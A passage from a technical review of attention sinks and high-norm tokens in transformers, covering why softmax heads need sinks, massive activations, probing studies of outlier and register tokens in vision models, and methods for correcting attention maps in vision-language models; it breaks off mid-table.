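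The theorem concerns a single layer with one softmax head. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level such that every model whose worst-case error stays below it gives BOS at least 1 − ε of the attention at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof works by contradiction:

1. BOS sees only itself and must output zero, so its value vector must be close to zero.
2. Suppose the head often gives noticeable attention to an ordinary token where there is no trigger. The output must still be close to zero, so that token's value must be close to zero as well.
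3. This would have to hold for a whole range of tokens, including two with clearly different content. Put each of them between BOS and a trigger. The correct averages differ, but the head has erased the difference and cannot get both right.

The argument applies to any attention whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant, provided that adding a token never raises another token's weight. It does not apply to ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and does not normalize the rest. Ran-Milo constructed a ReLU head that solves the task perfectly with no attention to BOS.

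For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. These models consist of attention alone, without MLPs or a residual stream. Ran-Milo studied models with several heads and residual connections only in experiments, on inputs of 16 tokens, and one head in a four-layer model had no sink. The theorem holds regardless of how a model was trained, but it does not show that heads in language models are given tasks of this kind, and it does not address high norms. Súkeník and colleagues also object that the proof requires any pair of tokens that occurs in a text to also occur in second and third place, which is unrealistic because real token vectors contain information about position. Their version allows for position and includes Ran-Milo's main theorem as a special case. Under conditions they checked in language models,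 a head outputs zero for a token if and only if that token attends to the sink.

Training experiments support the idea that sinks switch heads off. Sun, Canziani and colleagues gave each head a gate that can scale its output down to zero, based on the token's current vector. This cut the share of sink heads from 46 to 6 percent, while a gate with a fixed setting cut it only to 41 percent. Removing the normalization from attention has been harder in practice. *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) reports that Softpick, a rectified form of attention that needs no sink, nearly matches softmax in small models but falls behind in larger ones.

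In Ran-Milo's task, the head outputs nothing when it attends to BOS. This attention disappears at the trigger, which makes that position the informative part of the attention map.

### How normalization produces a constant

Sinks often coincide with massive activations. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that in Llama 2 7B, the first token's norm and the attention it receives jump at the same layer, and suggests that the norm comes first. Length cannot raise attention directly, because the model first rescales each vector. Llama models do this with RMSNorm, which (leaving out a learned scale) is

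$$\tilde x=\sqrt d\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

RMSNorm makes any two tokens with the same extreme coordinates almost identical at the input to attention, whatever words they stand for. For example, if a vector has 4,096 coordinates of size 0.2, RMSNorm turns each of them into 1. If two of the coordinates are raised to 2,000, the vector's norm rises from 12.8 to about 2,830, and RMSNorm turns those two into about 45 and the others into less than 0.005. Tokens that share these extreme coordinates also have almost identical keys, so a head can learn queries that point toward this one fixed key. Sun, Canziani and colleagues described this mechanism and found that it needs enough dimensions per head: only 4 percent of heads had a sink with 8 dimensions per head, compared with 46 percent with 128.

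The first token gets its extreme coordinates because of the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Other tokens average many values, which partly cancel, while the first token keeps its own value at full length. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, measured an average attention output of length 0.87 for the first token and 0.59 for the token 64 places later in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The MLPs then amplify this difference. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, in the layer that creates the massive activations, the MLP's output in each extreme coordinate grows with the square of the input's component along one direction, so it becomes very large only for tokens that point that way. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the sudden increase in Qwen3-4B to a single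 layer. After that layer, the first token's vector kept nearly the same direction across layers and inputs, and sinks appeared in the next layer.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that changing the normalization can separate sinks from massive activations. They trained models with other rescaling methods, including DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately, so an extreme coordinate cannot shrink the others. The DynamicTanh model still used the first token as its sink but made it recognizable without a massive activation. They also added a second RMSNorm to the output of each block, which prevents any block from adding huge values to the residual stream. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but 45 percent of heads still had a sink.

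Conversely, in the model trained only on predictions beyond the first 1,024 tokens, the share of sink heads fell to 13 percent while the largest activation rose to 38,470. Sinks therefore often form through massive activations, but neither requires the other.

### Gradient sinks

If the next layer rescales every vector anyway, it is puzzling that training produces such large ones. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, looked for the reason in backpropagation, the step in training that passes gradients (signals for how to change each number) backward through the network. Attention weights determine how much of each later token's gradient g_t reaches the value vector of token s:

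$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}A_{ts}\,g_t$$

If 1,000 later tokens each give the sink an attention weight of 0.9, it receives the equivalent of 900 full gradients, provided they point the same way, since gradients in random directions would largely cancel. Across six models, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. RMSNorm divides the gradient passing back through it by roughly the size of its input vector, so a very long vector reduces how much of this large gradient reaches the earlier layers.

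To test this, Chen and colleagues multiplied each value vector by ‖v‖²/(‖v‖² + C), which mainly weakens the gradients of short value vectors such as the sink's. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average to about 6 times. The sinks remained, but the massive activations clearly shrank. Because the change also shortens the value vectors, they trained a control model in which only the gradients changed, and the result was similar. This is strong evidence that sinks help cause massive activations during training, at least in small Llama-like models.

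It is probably not the only cause, given how large the activations grew in the long-text model, which had few sinks. The two results do not strictly conflict, because a head can fall below the 30 percent cutoff for a sink and still receive large gradients from thousands of tokens.

This account suggests that a sink's high norm is a by-product of training rather than a measure of how much the token matters to the input. It assumes the sink exists, so it does not establish what attention to the sink means.

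### Different circuits in different models

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. One term of each attention score is therefore the product of this bias and the key, and it is the same for all queries. The first layer's MLP turns the position embedding of the first token into a vector with three extreme coordinates, and the key matrices align this vector with the query bias. The team changed one component at a time and measured the average attention to the first position:

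| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Replace the first position embedding with the second | 0.017 |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Set the key weights for the three extreme coordinates to zero | 0.367 |
| Set the key weights for three random coordinates to zero | 0.563 |

The sink depends on position and hardly at all on the word. Many models with sinks have no query bias, and others have no MLPs or no position embeddings. Although Ran-Milo and colleagues traced only GPT-2, their conclusion that no single circuit produces the sinks in all models follows from these differences. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports sinks on the first token even in two-layer attention-only networks with a causal mask and no position embeddings.

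Peng and colleagues found a similar contrast between larger models. Removing BOS lowered the share of sink heads only in the first two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but in Mistral-7B it lowered the share from 87 to 2 percent. A correction designed for one model's sink may therefore fail on another's. The meaning of the attention can also differ, since in GPT-2 part of it is a fixed default that does not depend on the query.

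### Room for a message

In a left-to-right model, BOS cannot carry information about the text, because it attends only to itself and its vector is the same for every text. If the first token is an ordinary word, RMSNorm removes nearly all information about which word it is once the massive activations appear. Periods and line breaks come later and could take in context, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which keeps out information from other tokens.

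A constant vector can still be useful. Súkeník and colleagues mention a proposal that sinks tag later tokens with a shared vector, which later layers use, for example, to compute averages. The text determines which tokens receive the tag, so anyone who discards all attention to sinks as null would miss such a signal.

Most of these arguments depend on the causal mask, which ordinary ViTs do not have. Every patch can attend to the whole image, and the outliers in DINOv2-g stand out only from about layer 15 of 40. A patch therefore has many layers to gather information about the image before its norm grows, so it is much more plausible that high-norm patches carry information about the input than that BOS does.

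## What probing finds inside the artifact tokens

A linear probe is the standard tool for checking whether a vector carries information about the input. A researcher runs many images or texts through a finished model, saves one vector x from each, and trains a simple classifier to predict some property from x alone, such as the type of aircraft in the image:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\;(w_c\cdot x+b_c)$$

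Each class c has a list of weights w_c and a constant b_c, and the probe picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only these numbers, not the large model. If the probe correctly classifies images that weren't in its training data, x must contain information about the aircraft that a weighted sum can extract.

A probe can score well on information that the model does not use. For example, the aircraft type could be in a vector that every later layer ignores. A probe can also score badly when the information is present, because the information may be in a form that a weighted sum misses, or the probe may have had too few examples to find it.

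### One outlier patch or one ordinary patch

Darcet and colleagues used probes to test their idea that the outlier patches in DINOv2-g store information about the whole image. If they are right, an outlier should have lost information about its own patch and gained some about the rest of the image.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" trained one probe to predict a token's position in the grid and another to reconstruct the pixels of its patch. The position probe was right for 41.7 percent of ordinary tokens and 22.8 percent of high-norm outliers. When it was wrong, it missed by an average of about 1.4 patches for ordinary tokens and 6.6 for outliers. The pixel error was also higher for outliers, at 25.2 compared with 18.4 for ordinary tokens, although outliers come mostly from plain areas, which should be the easiest to reconstruct.

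Some position information remains in the outliers, since random guessing on a 16-by-16 grid would find the right place only 0.4 percent of the time. The probes may also exaggerate the loss. The team appears to have trained each probe on all the tokens together, and only about 2 percent of tokens are outliers, so errors on outliers had little effect on training. A probe trained on outliers alone might do better.

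To test for information about the whole image, the team picked one token at random from each image, either an outlier or an ordinary patch, and trained a classifier on these tokens. On all 14 datasets, classifiers trained on outliers were more accurate than those trained on ordinary patches. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, on six of the datasets, with the CLS token for comparison.

| Dataset | CLS | Outlier patch | Ordinary patch |
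|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 87.3 | 79.1 | 17.1 |
| Cars | 91.5 | 85.2 | 10.8 |
| Birds | 91.3 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Flowers | 99.7 | 99.6 | 59.5 |
| ImageNet (1,000 mixed classes) | 86.0 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| Places205 (scenes) | 66.4 | 55.1 | 53.1 |

The pixels in a patch of plain sky are not enough to identify an aircraft, so these vectors must contain information from elsewhere in the image. This is the best evidence that outliers encode image content.

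The gap between outliers and ordinary patches was very large on the aircraft dataset, which has only about 10,000 images, and nearly vanished on ImageNet and Places205, which have more than a million each. An ordinary patch shows a wing in one image and tarmac in the next, so a probe may need many examples to find what such vectors have in common. A later replication that used 200,000 ImageNet images instead of the full 1.2 million fits this explanation. Outliers scored 68.3 percent, almost the same as before, while ordinary patches fell from 65.8 to 50.0. Ordinary patches therefore seem to hold much information about the whole image too, but a probe learns to read it from outliers with far fewer examples. The small datasets also require finer distinctions, so their size may not be the only cause of the gap.

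### Replication in other vision models

In that replication, Baxevanakis and colleagues ran the same probes on six models. They labeled the 2 percent of tokens with the highest norms as outliers, so some tokens get this label even in models that have no real outliers. The table shows the probes' accuracy, in percent, at predicting the image's ImageNet class and the token's position.

| Model | Class, ordinary | Class, outlier | Position, ordinary | Position, outlier |
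|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 50.0 | 68.3 | 45.5 | 7.6 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2 | 69.5 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2 | 79.0 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| DINOv2-S | 55.6 | 57.0 | 28.1 | 19.2 |
| Swin-S | 74.1 | 76.2 | 19.4 | 13.4 |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3 | 63.5 | 37.8 | 100.0 |

The finding about whole-image information also holds in the other two plain ViTs with outliers. One outlier token scored higher than an ordinary one by 10.3 points in OpenCLIP-B and by 9.8 in DeiT3-M. In DINOv2-S, whose norm maps are clean, the gap was 1.4 points, so picking the highest-norm tokens does not produce a large gap by itself.

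The loss of local information replicates less well. The team writes that outliers also did worse on both local tasks in the smaller models, but its position results don't support this. In OpenCLIP-B, the probe located outliers correctly more often than ordinary tokens, although its average error was larger for outliers (6.4 patches against 3.9). In DeiT3-M, the two accuracies were almost equal. The probe could hardly locate any token in these two models, so accuracy on outliers could not fall much below accuracy on ordinary tokens. The team attributes the DINOv2 models' higher scores to the part of their training in which they predict the content of hidden patches.

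Pixel reconstruction gave a clearer result. The error was higher for outliers than for ordinary tokens by 175 percent in DINOv2-g, 88 percent in DeiT3-M and 72 percent in OpenCLIP-B. But it was also 36 percent higher for the tokens classed as outliers in DINOv2-S, which has no true outliers, so some of the difference arises without them.

PVT showed the reverse pattern. Its high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary ones for classification, but the probe identified their position every time. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to PVT's convolutions, which mix each patch with its neighbors and so preserve the layout of the image. The probe's accuracy rose steadily as they narrowed the selection from the top half of norms to the top 2 percent.

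The perfect score may have a simpler explanation. PVT's final grid has 49 positions (7 by 7), so 2 percent of its tokens is about one high-norm token per image. If that token is nearly always in the same cell, the probe can predict its position just by detecting its high norm. The position would then be readable from the vector even if the model had not stored it there for any purpose. Counting how often PVT's high-norm tokens fall in each cell would show whether this is the case.

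In Swin, probes on high-norm tokens did slightly better than probes on ordinary tokens at classification and pixel reconstruction, but worse at predicting position. Neither hierarchical model's results support the idea that high-norm tokens have replaced their patches' content with a summary of the image.

### What registers add to the CLS token

If registers take over the outliers' role, they should hold similar information. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested this on three DINOv2 models with four registers each. A classifier given the CLS token and the average patch vector scored 82.3, 85.1 and 86.6 percent on ImageNet for the small, base and large models. Adding all four registers changed these scores by less than 0.2 points, so the registers evidently held no information useful for recognizing ImageNet classes that the other tokens lacked.

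Replacing CLS with the registers lowered the scores by 0.7, 1.6 and 0.04 points. The team takes these high scores as further proof that registers hold information about the whole image. But the classifier still received the patch average, which may account for most of each score. Without a score for the patch average alone, the experiment does not show what the registers contributed.

### Catch, tag, release

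BOS has the same vector for every text, so a probe on it can find nothing about the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard such near-constant vectors as implicit parameters of the model. Sinks that appear later, for example on punctuation, differ in that their positions depend on the text.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, proposed that these later sinks sort the tokens of a text into groups. They named the mechanism "catch, tag, release" after the way biologists track fish:

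1. Several tokens direct most of their attention to the same sink (catch).
2. The head therefore adds nearly the same vector, the sink's transformed value, to each of them (tag).
3. The tokens carry this shared direction along in the residual stream, where later layers can use it to find them again (release).

The paper illustrates this with a small task. Given a list of numbers containing one SEP, the model must output the average of the numbers after it. Suppose the list is 3, 1, SEP, 2, 4. Each number x starts as the vector (x, −1), where the second coordinate is reserved for the tag, and SEP starts as (0, −100). In the first layer, the attention score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. The final 4 scores 100 with SEP and at most 17 with any number, so almost all its attention goes to SEP. The head copies only SEP's second coordinate, flips its sign, and adds the resulting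 100 to the tag of the 4. The same happens to the 2.

After this layer, the vectors are (3, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0), (2, 99) and (4, 99). The second layer attends equally to every token with a large tag and averages their first coordinates, which gives 3. The model needed SEP to identify which numbers to average, although SEP contributed no number itself.

Zhang and colleagues write that simple tasks such as averaging make this mechanism necessary, but their theorem proves only that it is sufficient. The theorem shows that weights they chose solve the task as the tag grows without limit. It does not rule out other weights that solve the task without a sink.

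Evidence from a real model comes from Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model. One head in layer 3 had two sinks in the example text. Coloring the head's outputs by their main principal components revealed two groups of tokens, divided by which sink they had attended to. A similar grouping was still visible at layer 17, which shows that the tags last but doesn't prove that any later layer uses them.

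They also compressed the model by half with each of three methods, only one of which deliberately preserves the simple weight structure behind the sinks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the three versions scored about equally on a test of general knowledge. As the number of examples rose to five, the version that preserved the structure outperformed the other two, one of which did not improve at all. Zhang and colleagues reason that the model needs tags to keep the examples apart. The result is consistent with this explanation, but the methods also differ in what else they remove from the weights.

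The revised version of *Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that probes found meaningful information in the tags, including whether a statement is true. *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs* explains that such a truth probe receives only the vector the model computes for a statement, and learns from examples to separate true statements from false ones. It also urges caution about the probe's output, because a probe can succeed by picking up any other difference between the two sets of statements. Even a genuine sign of truth in the tag need not affect what the model writes.

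If a sink's own vector hardly changes between texts, the information must lie in which tokens attend to the sink and how strongly. That information is then stored on the tagged tokens, so a probe on the sink itself would miss it.

### Texture in outliers, concepts in registers

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, disagree with Darcet's team about what outliers contain. Instead of linear probes, they used SAEs, which they trained on layer 8 vectors from DINOv2-small and from a version of it with four registers. They trained one SAE on the standard model's outliers, another on the registers, and, as controls, one on all the tokens of each model.

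To label a feature, the team collected the nine patches on which it was most active and had Gemma 3, a Google model that can read images, describe them. The register features formed groups around high-level concepts. The descriptions of outlier features repeatedly mentioned background and texture, and the team concluded that outliers are a "texture sink" that keeps such information away from the other patches. The features grouped similarly when the team mapped the vectors into CLIP's vector space.

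They then tested what the model depends on by removing features. For each image, they set the five most active features to zero, put the altered vectors back into the model, and measured how much the similarity to the original representation dropped. They repeated this with the five least active features.

| Features removed from | Drop, top five | Drop, bottom five |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
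| Outliers | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, standard model | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

It isn't safe to conclude, as Varma and colleagues do, that register features are about 150 times as important as outlier features for keeping the representation stable, or that this difference reflects a division of labor between concepts and texture.

It is doubtful that the patches Varma and colleagues selected are outliers. They took the 2.37 percent of patches with the highest norms, the share that Darcet's team measured in DINOv2-g, a far larger model. The small model has no outliers at its output, although they could exist at layer 8 and vanish later. Unless a plot of the norms at layer 8 shows a separate group, it is safer to assume that these are ordinary patches with slightly longer vectors. We would expect ordinary background patches to encode background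 texture.

The labels would be a problem even if the tokens were true outliers, because Gemma 3 described the pixels at each token's position. A token that sits on blue sky but encodes the type of aircraft would be labeled "blue sky", because the aircraft is not in the patch. A register has no patch, so the labels for its features must have come from some other part of the image. The two sets of labels may therefore differ because of which part of the image the captioning model was given. The CLIP comparison does not have this flaw, but it cannot correct for the choice of tokens.

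The results for the bottom five features weaken the removal experiment. If the top features carried the important concepts, removing the weakest ones should have done much less damage, but it did not. This may be because each SAE allowed exactly six active features per token. Any two sets of five out of six share at least four, so the two experiments removed almost the same features. If "bottom five" instead means features that were already inactive, removing them changed nothing, and the damage came from replacing the original vectors with the SAE's approximations, which were poor (cosine similarity of about 0.63 to the originals). A run that inserted the approximation with all its features intact would have separated the damage caused by the approximation from the damage caused by removing features.

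The figure of 150 also compares two different models. The control, which used the SAE for all tokens, lowered the similarity by only 0.65 percent in the standard model but by 7.86 percent in the model with registers. The outliers' 0.31 percent is about half the control's drop in the standard model, which is a large share if the control changed every token and the outlier test changed one in forty.

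Varma and colleagues' explanation for the bottom-five result weakens their main claim. They replaced whole registers with their average values, one after another. Replacing one made almost no difference, but after the second, the similarity dropped by about half, and the same five SAE features became the most active ones for every image. They conclude that the damage depends on how many registers still work and hardly on which features are missing. This is good evidence that the model needs its registers to function normally, but not that it needs the concepts in them.

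The texture account is therefore weak, and it leaves Darcet's aircraft result unexplained. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) also applies SAEs to outliers, but in CLIP. It accepts that outliers carry information about the whole image and looks for the features that hold it. A direct test of the two accounts would repeat Varma's experiment on DINOv2-g, with a norm cutoff that isolates real outliers, and run a classification probe on the same tokens.

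### When discarding the tokens loses information

A researcher mapping where things are in an image can drop true outliers and lose little information. Their vectors contain little about their own patches, and the neighboring patches usually show the same plain surface. Dropping a fixed percentage of tokens is riskier because it deletes ordinary patches in DINOv2-S and, in Swin, some patches that are slightly better than average for recognizing the image.

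A study of what the model represents about the whole image should keep the outliers, or at least CLS. In Darcet and colleagues' probes, CLS scored higher than a single outlier on 12 of the 14 datasets, so a list of the concepts in the final output would probably change little without the outliers. An account of how the information reached CLS might still need them. If the model first gathers the information in an outlier, such as a patch of sky, and then passes it to CLS, deleting that patch removes a step of the computation.

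Probing cannot show whether CLS uses the information in the outlier tokens. One could test this by swapping the outlier vectors between photographs of two aircraft partway through the network and checking whether the prediction from CLS changes. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that create the outliers, which makes related edits possible.

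In language models, the sink's vector and the attention it receives need separate treatment. An SAE can leave out the BOS vector without losing anything about the text. But attention to later sinks may record which tokens belong together, and an analysis that deletes it would also lose the reason a later head picks out that group. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* gives another reason to be careful about deleting attention to sinks, because its classifier uses that attention to detect false statements in a model's output. The classifier relies most on sinks with long value vectors, which are the ones that can add something to a head's output.

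*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) shows that sinks that look alike can work differently. Some heads use the sink only to suppress their update, while in others the sink collects information from the whole input and passes it on. A researcher therefore has to check a sink's value vector before discarding the sink. If the vector is close to zero, the sink is safe to drop, but if it has a large norm and changes with the input, the sink probably carries information.

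## Testing attention maps against what the model uses

A sink's value vector determines how much of the attention it receives has any effect. Suppose a head gives BOS a weight of 0.90 and a content word a weight of 0.10. After the head has transformed the two value vectors, BOS's is 0.05 long and the word's is 2.0 long. Their contributions to the head's output then have these lengths:

$$0.90\times 0.05=0.045\qquad\qquad 0.10\times 2.0=0.20$$

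An attention map would show BOS nine times as bright as the word, but the word contributes about 82 percent of the two lengths combined (0.20 of 0.245).

### Measuring contributions instead of weights

Kobayashi and colleagues introduced this calculation in 2020 and named it norm-based analysis. In place of the weight A_ij, it records

$$\left\lVert A_{ij}\,f(x_j)\right\rVert,\qquad f(x)=W_O\,(W_V\,x+b_V)$$

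where b_V is a constant that BERT adds to every value vector. If f(x) had about the same length for every token, the weights alone would give the same picture. In BERT it doesn't: in one head of layer 2, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

Clark and colleagues had suggested that a BERT head attends to SEP when nothing relevant is present, so that it adds little to the token's vector. The weights alone could not confirm this, because a head with a weight of 0.9 on SEP could still collect a lot from it. Kobayashi's team supported the suggestion by finding that SEP's contributions are small, because its transformed vectors tend to be shortest where its weights are largest. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for SEP and −0.06 for ordinary tokens (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation was weaker for CLS (−0.34) and for commas and periods (−0.25)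 than for SEP, so there is less reason to discount attention to those tokens.

The length of a contribution can also be misleading. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long contribution that is the same for every text gives no information about the particular text being analyzed.

Testing whether contributions make better maps than weights requires a reference that doesn't depend on the model. Translation is a suitable task because people can mark which German word each English word translates. Kobayashi's team trained German-to-English systems and matched each English word to the German word with either the largest weight or the largest contribution. Compared with the human matches, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8 percent with weights and 25.0 percent with contributions. The error rate of fast_align, a standard word-matching program, was 28.4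 percent. Much of the difference between weights and contributions came from the end-of-sentence token, which received large weights but had short vectors.

The 4.8-point gap is modest, since the weight-based error had a standard deviation of 3.7 points over five training runs. Choosing the best layer also requires the human answers. Picking the layer with the largest average contribution would avoid this, but that rule found the best layer only when the team matched attention to the English word the system had just read. When they matched it to the word the system was about to write, the rule gave an error rate of 83 percent.

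*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test on newer models. The researchers checked whether each explanation method pointed to the verb's subject in 29,000 text samples where the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. ALTI-Logit adds up contributions over all layers and treats the attention weights as given, while AttnLRP also gives credit to the queries and keys that produced the weights. In Llama-3.2-1B, the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens in 69 percent of cases for ALTI-Logit and 88 percent for AttnLRP, compared with 24 percent for random scores.

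In the five examples that Arras and colleagues plotted for this model, ALTI-Logit also gave high importance to the start-of-text token. Measuring contributions therefore doesn't always remove the sink from an explanation. The token may really affect the prediction, if the sink's constant vector makes the model prefer one verb form by default. The ranking was reversed in the smallest GPT-2, where ALTI-Logit scored 87 percent and AttnLRP 71 percent, so a method that passes such a test on one model may fail on another. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal.

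A known target is also limited as evidence because the model may have found the answer somewhere else in the input. Arras and colleagues counted only sentences where the model chose the right verb form, but a model can do that using another cue, such as a second noun with the same grammatical number as the subject.

### Deleting the sink and rescaling the rest

Deleting the sink from the map and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one can make a head that contributes little look influential. For example, a head might give BOS a weight of 0.90 and three words 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Rescaling changes the words' weights to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If BOS's value vector is zero and the words' value vectors each have length 1, the head's output has a length of at most 0.1. A head with no sink could have the same rescaled map and an output up to ten times as long.

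The error grows when a researcher averages several heads. Suppose a second head gives the same three words weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The plain average of the two heads is 0.08, 0.065 and 0.405, so the third word leads the first by a factor of five. If the researcher rescales the idle head before averaging, the result is 0.35, 0.2 and 0.45, and the lead shrinks to a factor of about 1.3. Plotting software can introduce the same distortion when it stretches each map's colors to fit the largest remaining weight. It is safer to leave the small weights unscaled and use one color scale for all heads, or to plot contributions.

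### Sinks on image tokens

Vision-language models (VLMs) answer questions about images. An image encoder, usually a ViT, turns the image into tokens. A small network converts these into the language model's format, and the language model processes them together with the question. To see which parts of the image a VLM used, researchers plot the attention from the words to the image tokens.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that these maps have bright patches in places unrelated to the word. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a VLM built on a descendant of Llama 2, the patches stayed in the same places whether the word was "knife" or "cup". The vectors of the tokens at these patches had extreme values in coordinates 1415 and 2533, where Llama 2 has its massive activations. Kang and colleagues called these tokens visual attention sinks, and counted a token as one if its value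 in either coordinate was at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector.

Hiding the sinks from the text tokens hardly changed the model's scores, while hiding the same number of random image tokens lowered them a lot. The sinks' contributions were also much smaller than those of other image tokens. Their location is weaker evidence that the model makes little use of them, because 90.5 percent of sinks in the Pascal-VOC dataset were on background, but so were 82.9 percent of all image tokens.

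The team reasoned that attention to sinks is a surplus the model could spend on the image. Their method, Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR), works without training:

1. Discard every head that gives less than 0.2 of its attention to the image.
2. Of the remaining heads, keep those in which ordinary image tokens receive most of the image attention. The cutoff is 80 percent for general questions.
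3. In these heads, take away 60 percent of the attention on every sink, including BOS and other sinks in the text.
4. Give it to the ordinary image tokens in proportion to the attention they already have.

For example, suppose a head gives 0.50 of its attention to BOS, 0.05 to an image sink, 0.30 and 0.10 to two ordinary patches, and 0.05 to the question. The head passes both filters because 0.40 of the 0.45 it gives to the image goes to ordinary patches. VAR moves 0.30 from BOS and 0.03 from the image sink to the two patches, which raises them to about 0.55 and 0.18.

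VAR raised the scores of all six models on every benchmark, mostly by small amounts. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 62.0 to 63.5 percent on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people. The newer Qwen2-VL-7B gained 0.2 points on GQA and 2.3 on VizWiz.

Without head selection, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks tested. Kang and colleagues explain that other heads serve other functions. The collapse is also less surprising given how much an idle head would change. A head with 0.90 of its attention on BOS and 0.10 on the image would now give the image 0.64, and would add more than six times its usual image contribution to the residual stream. Hiding a few image sinks does not cause such an increase, so the two results are compatible.

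### The direction of a sink's key

It remained unclear what makes an image token a sink. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, by Dengjia Zhang and colleagues, answers this with measurements on ten VLMs from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Pixtral and Gemma-4). The team used V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large photographs. Each question has a box around the relevant object, and the boxes cover 0.3 to 0.4 percent of the image tokens.

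They counted an image token as a sink if it was outside the box and received at least 100 times an even share of the question's attention to the image. They measured each model at the layer where its sinks were strongest, excluding the first quarter of the layers. In seven of the ten models, one to five sinks per image received between 24 and 81 percent of the image attention. In the other three, sinks received at most 12 percent. When they replaced the question with a generic prompt, the set of sinks stayed almost the same.

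The language model seems to affect the sinks' share of image attention more than the image encoder does. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an encoder, but the sinks received 2 percent of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24 percent in InternVL3.5-8B, which uses a newer language model. Because this compares two finished products, other differences in training could also have contributed.

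In left-to-right language models, the sink's key works like a constant bias that attracts most queries. If image sinks arise in the same way, their keys should point in the same direction as the key of the text sink, which is the text token that gets the most attention. To test this, the team computed a centered cosine similarity:

$$\tilde c_j=\frac{(k_j-\bar k)\cdot(k_{t}-\bar k)}{\lVert k_j-\bar k\rVert\,\lVert k_{t}-\bar k\rVert}$$

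k_j is the key of image token j, k_t is the text sink's key, and k̄ is the average key of all image tokens. Subtracting k̄ removes whatever the image keys have in common. A value of 1 means token j's key differs from the average image key in exactly the direction of the text sink.

The team scored this detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sink ranks above a randomly chosen other image token. Guessing gives 0.5. The centered cosine scored at least 0.99 in all seven models with sinks. Ranking tokens by vector norm worked in the Qwen3-based models and Pixtral, but its AUC fell to 0.25 in the smallest Gemma-4, where sinks tended to have shorter vectors than other tokens, so a norm map of that model would miss its sinks.

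When sinks are rare, a ranking with an AUC of 0.99 can still identify them poorly. With about 1,080 image tokens and fewer than three sinks, roughly ten ordinary tokens can outrank a typical sink. When we select as many top-ranked tokens as there are sinks, only 7 percent of the selected tokens are sinks in the smallest Gemma-4, compared with at least 95 percent in the Qwen3-based models.

The team also tested whether the direction causes the attention, using 20 images and the four models that have sinks and full attention in every layer. Removing the direction from the sinks' keys in Qwen3-VL-8B cut their share of the image attention from 68 percent to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66 percent. In the reverse test, the team gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, and those tokens then received between 91 and 97 percent of the image attention. Both results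 are much stronger evidence than the cosine alone, because the team changed only the keys.

### Editing the keys

The finding leads to a correction that removes image sinks from an attention map. In each layer, and for each set of keys, the edit works as follows:

1. Compute the centered cosine of every image token and mark those above 0.5.
2. If more than 2 percent of the image tokens are marked, leave the layer alone, since the alignment then belongs to the image as a whole.
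3. Let û be the text sink's key scaled to length 1. For each marked token, replace the part of its key that points along û with the median for all image tokens:

$$k_j\leftarrow k_j-\left(k_j\cdot\hat u-\operatorname{median}_{m}\,(k_m\cdot\hat u)\right)\hat u$$

Suppose a sink's key extends 5 units along û, the median is 1, and the query extends 2 units along it. Ignoring the usual scaling, the edit lowers the sink's score by (5 − 1) × 2 = 8, which reduces its attention relative to any unedited token by a factor of about 3,000. The edit leaves queries and values unchanged, so the token receives less attention but its value vector stays the same.

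Setting the component along û to the median rather than zero matters in Pixtral because its image keys mostly point away from the text sink, so a key with no component along û would still stand out. Setting the component to zero reduced the sink's share of the image attention only from 49 to 25 percent, while using the median reduced it to zero.

The table gives percentages before and after the edit for the four models with full attention and sinks, and for one small model without strong sinks.

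| Model | Largest share of image attention on one token | Top patch inside the target box | Attention on the text sink | Correct answers |
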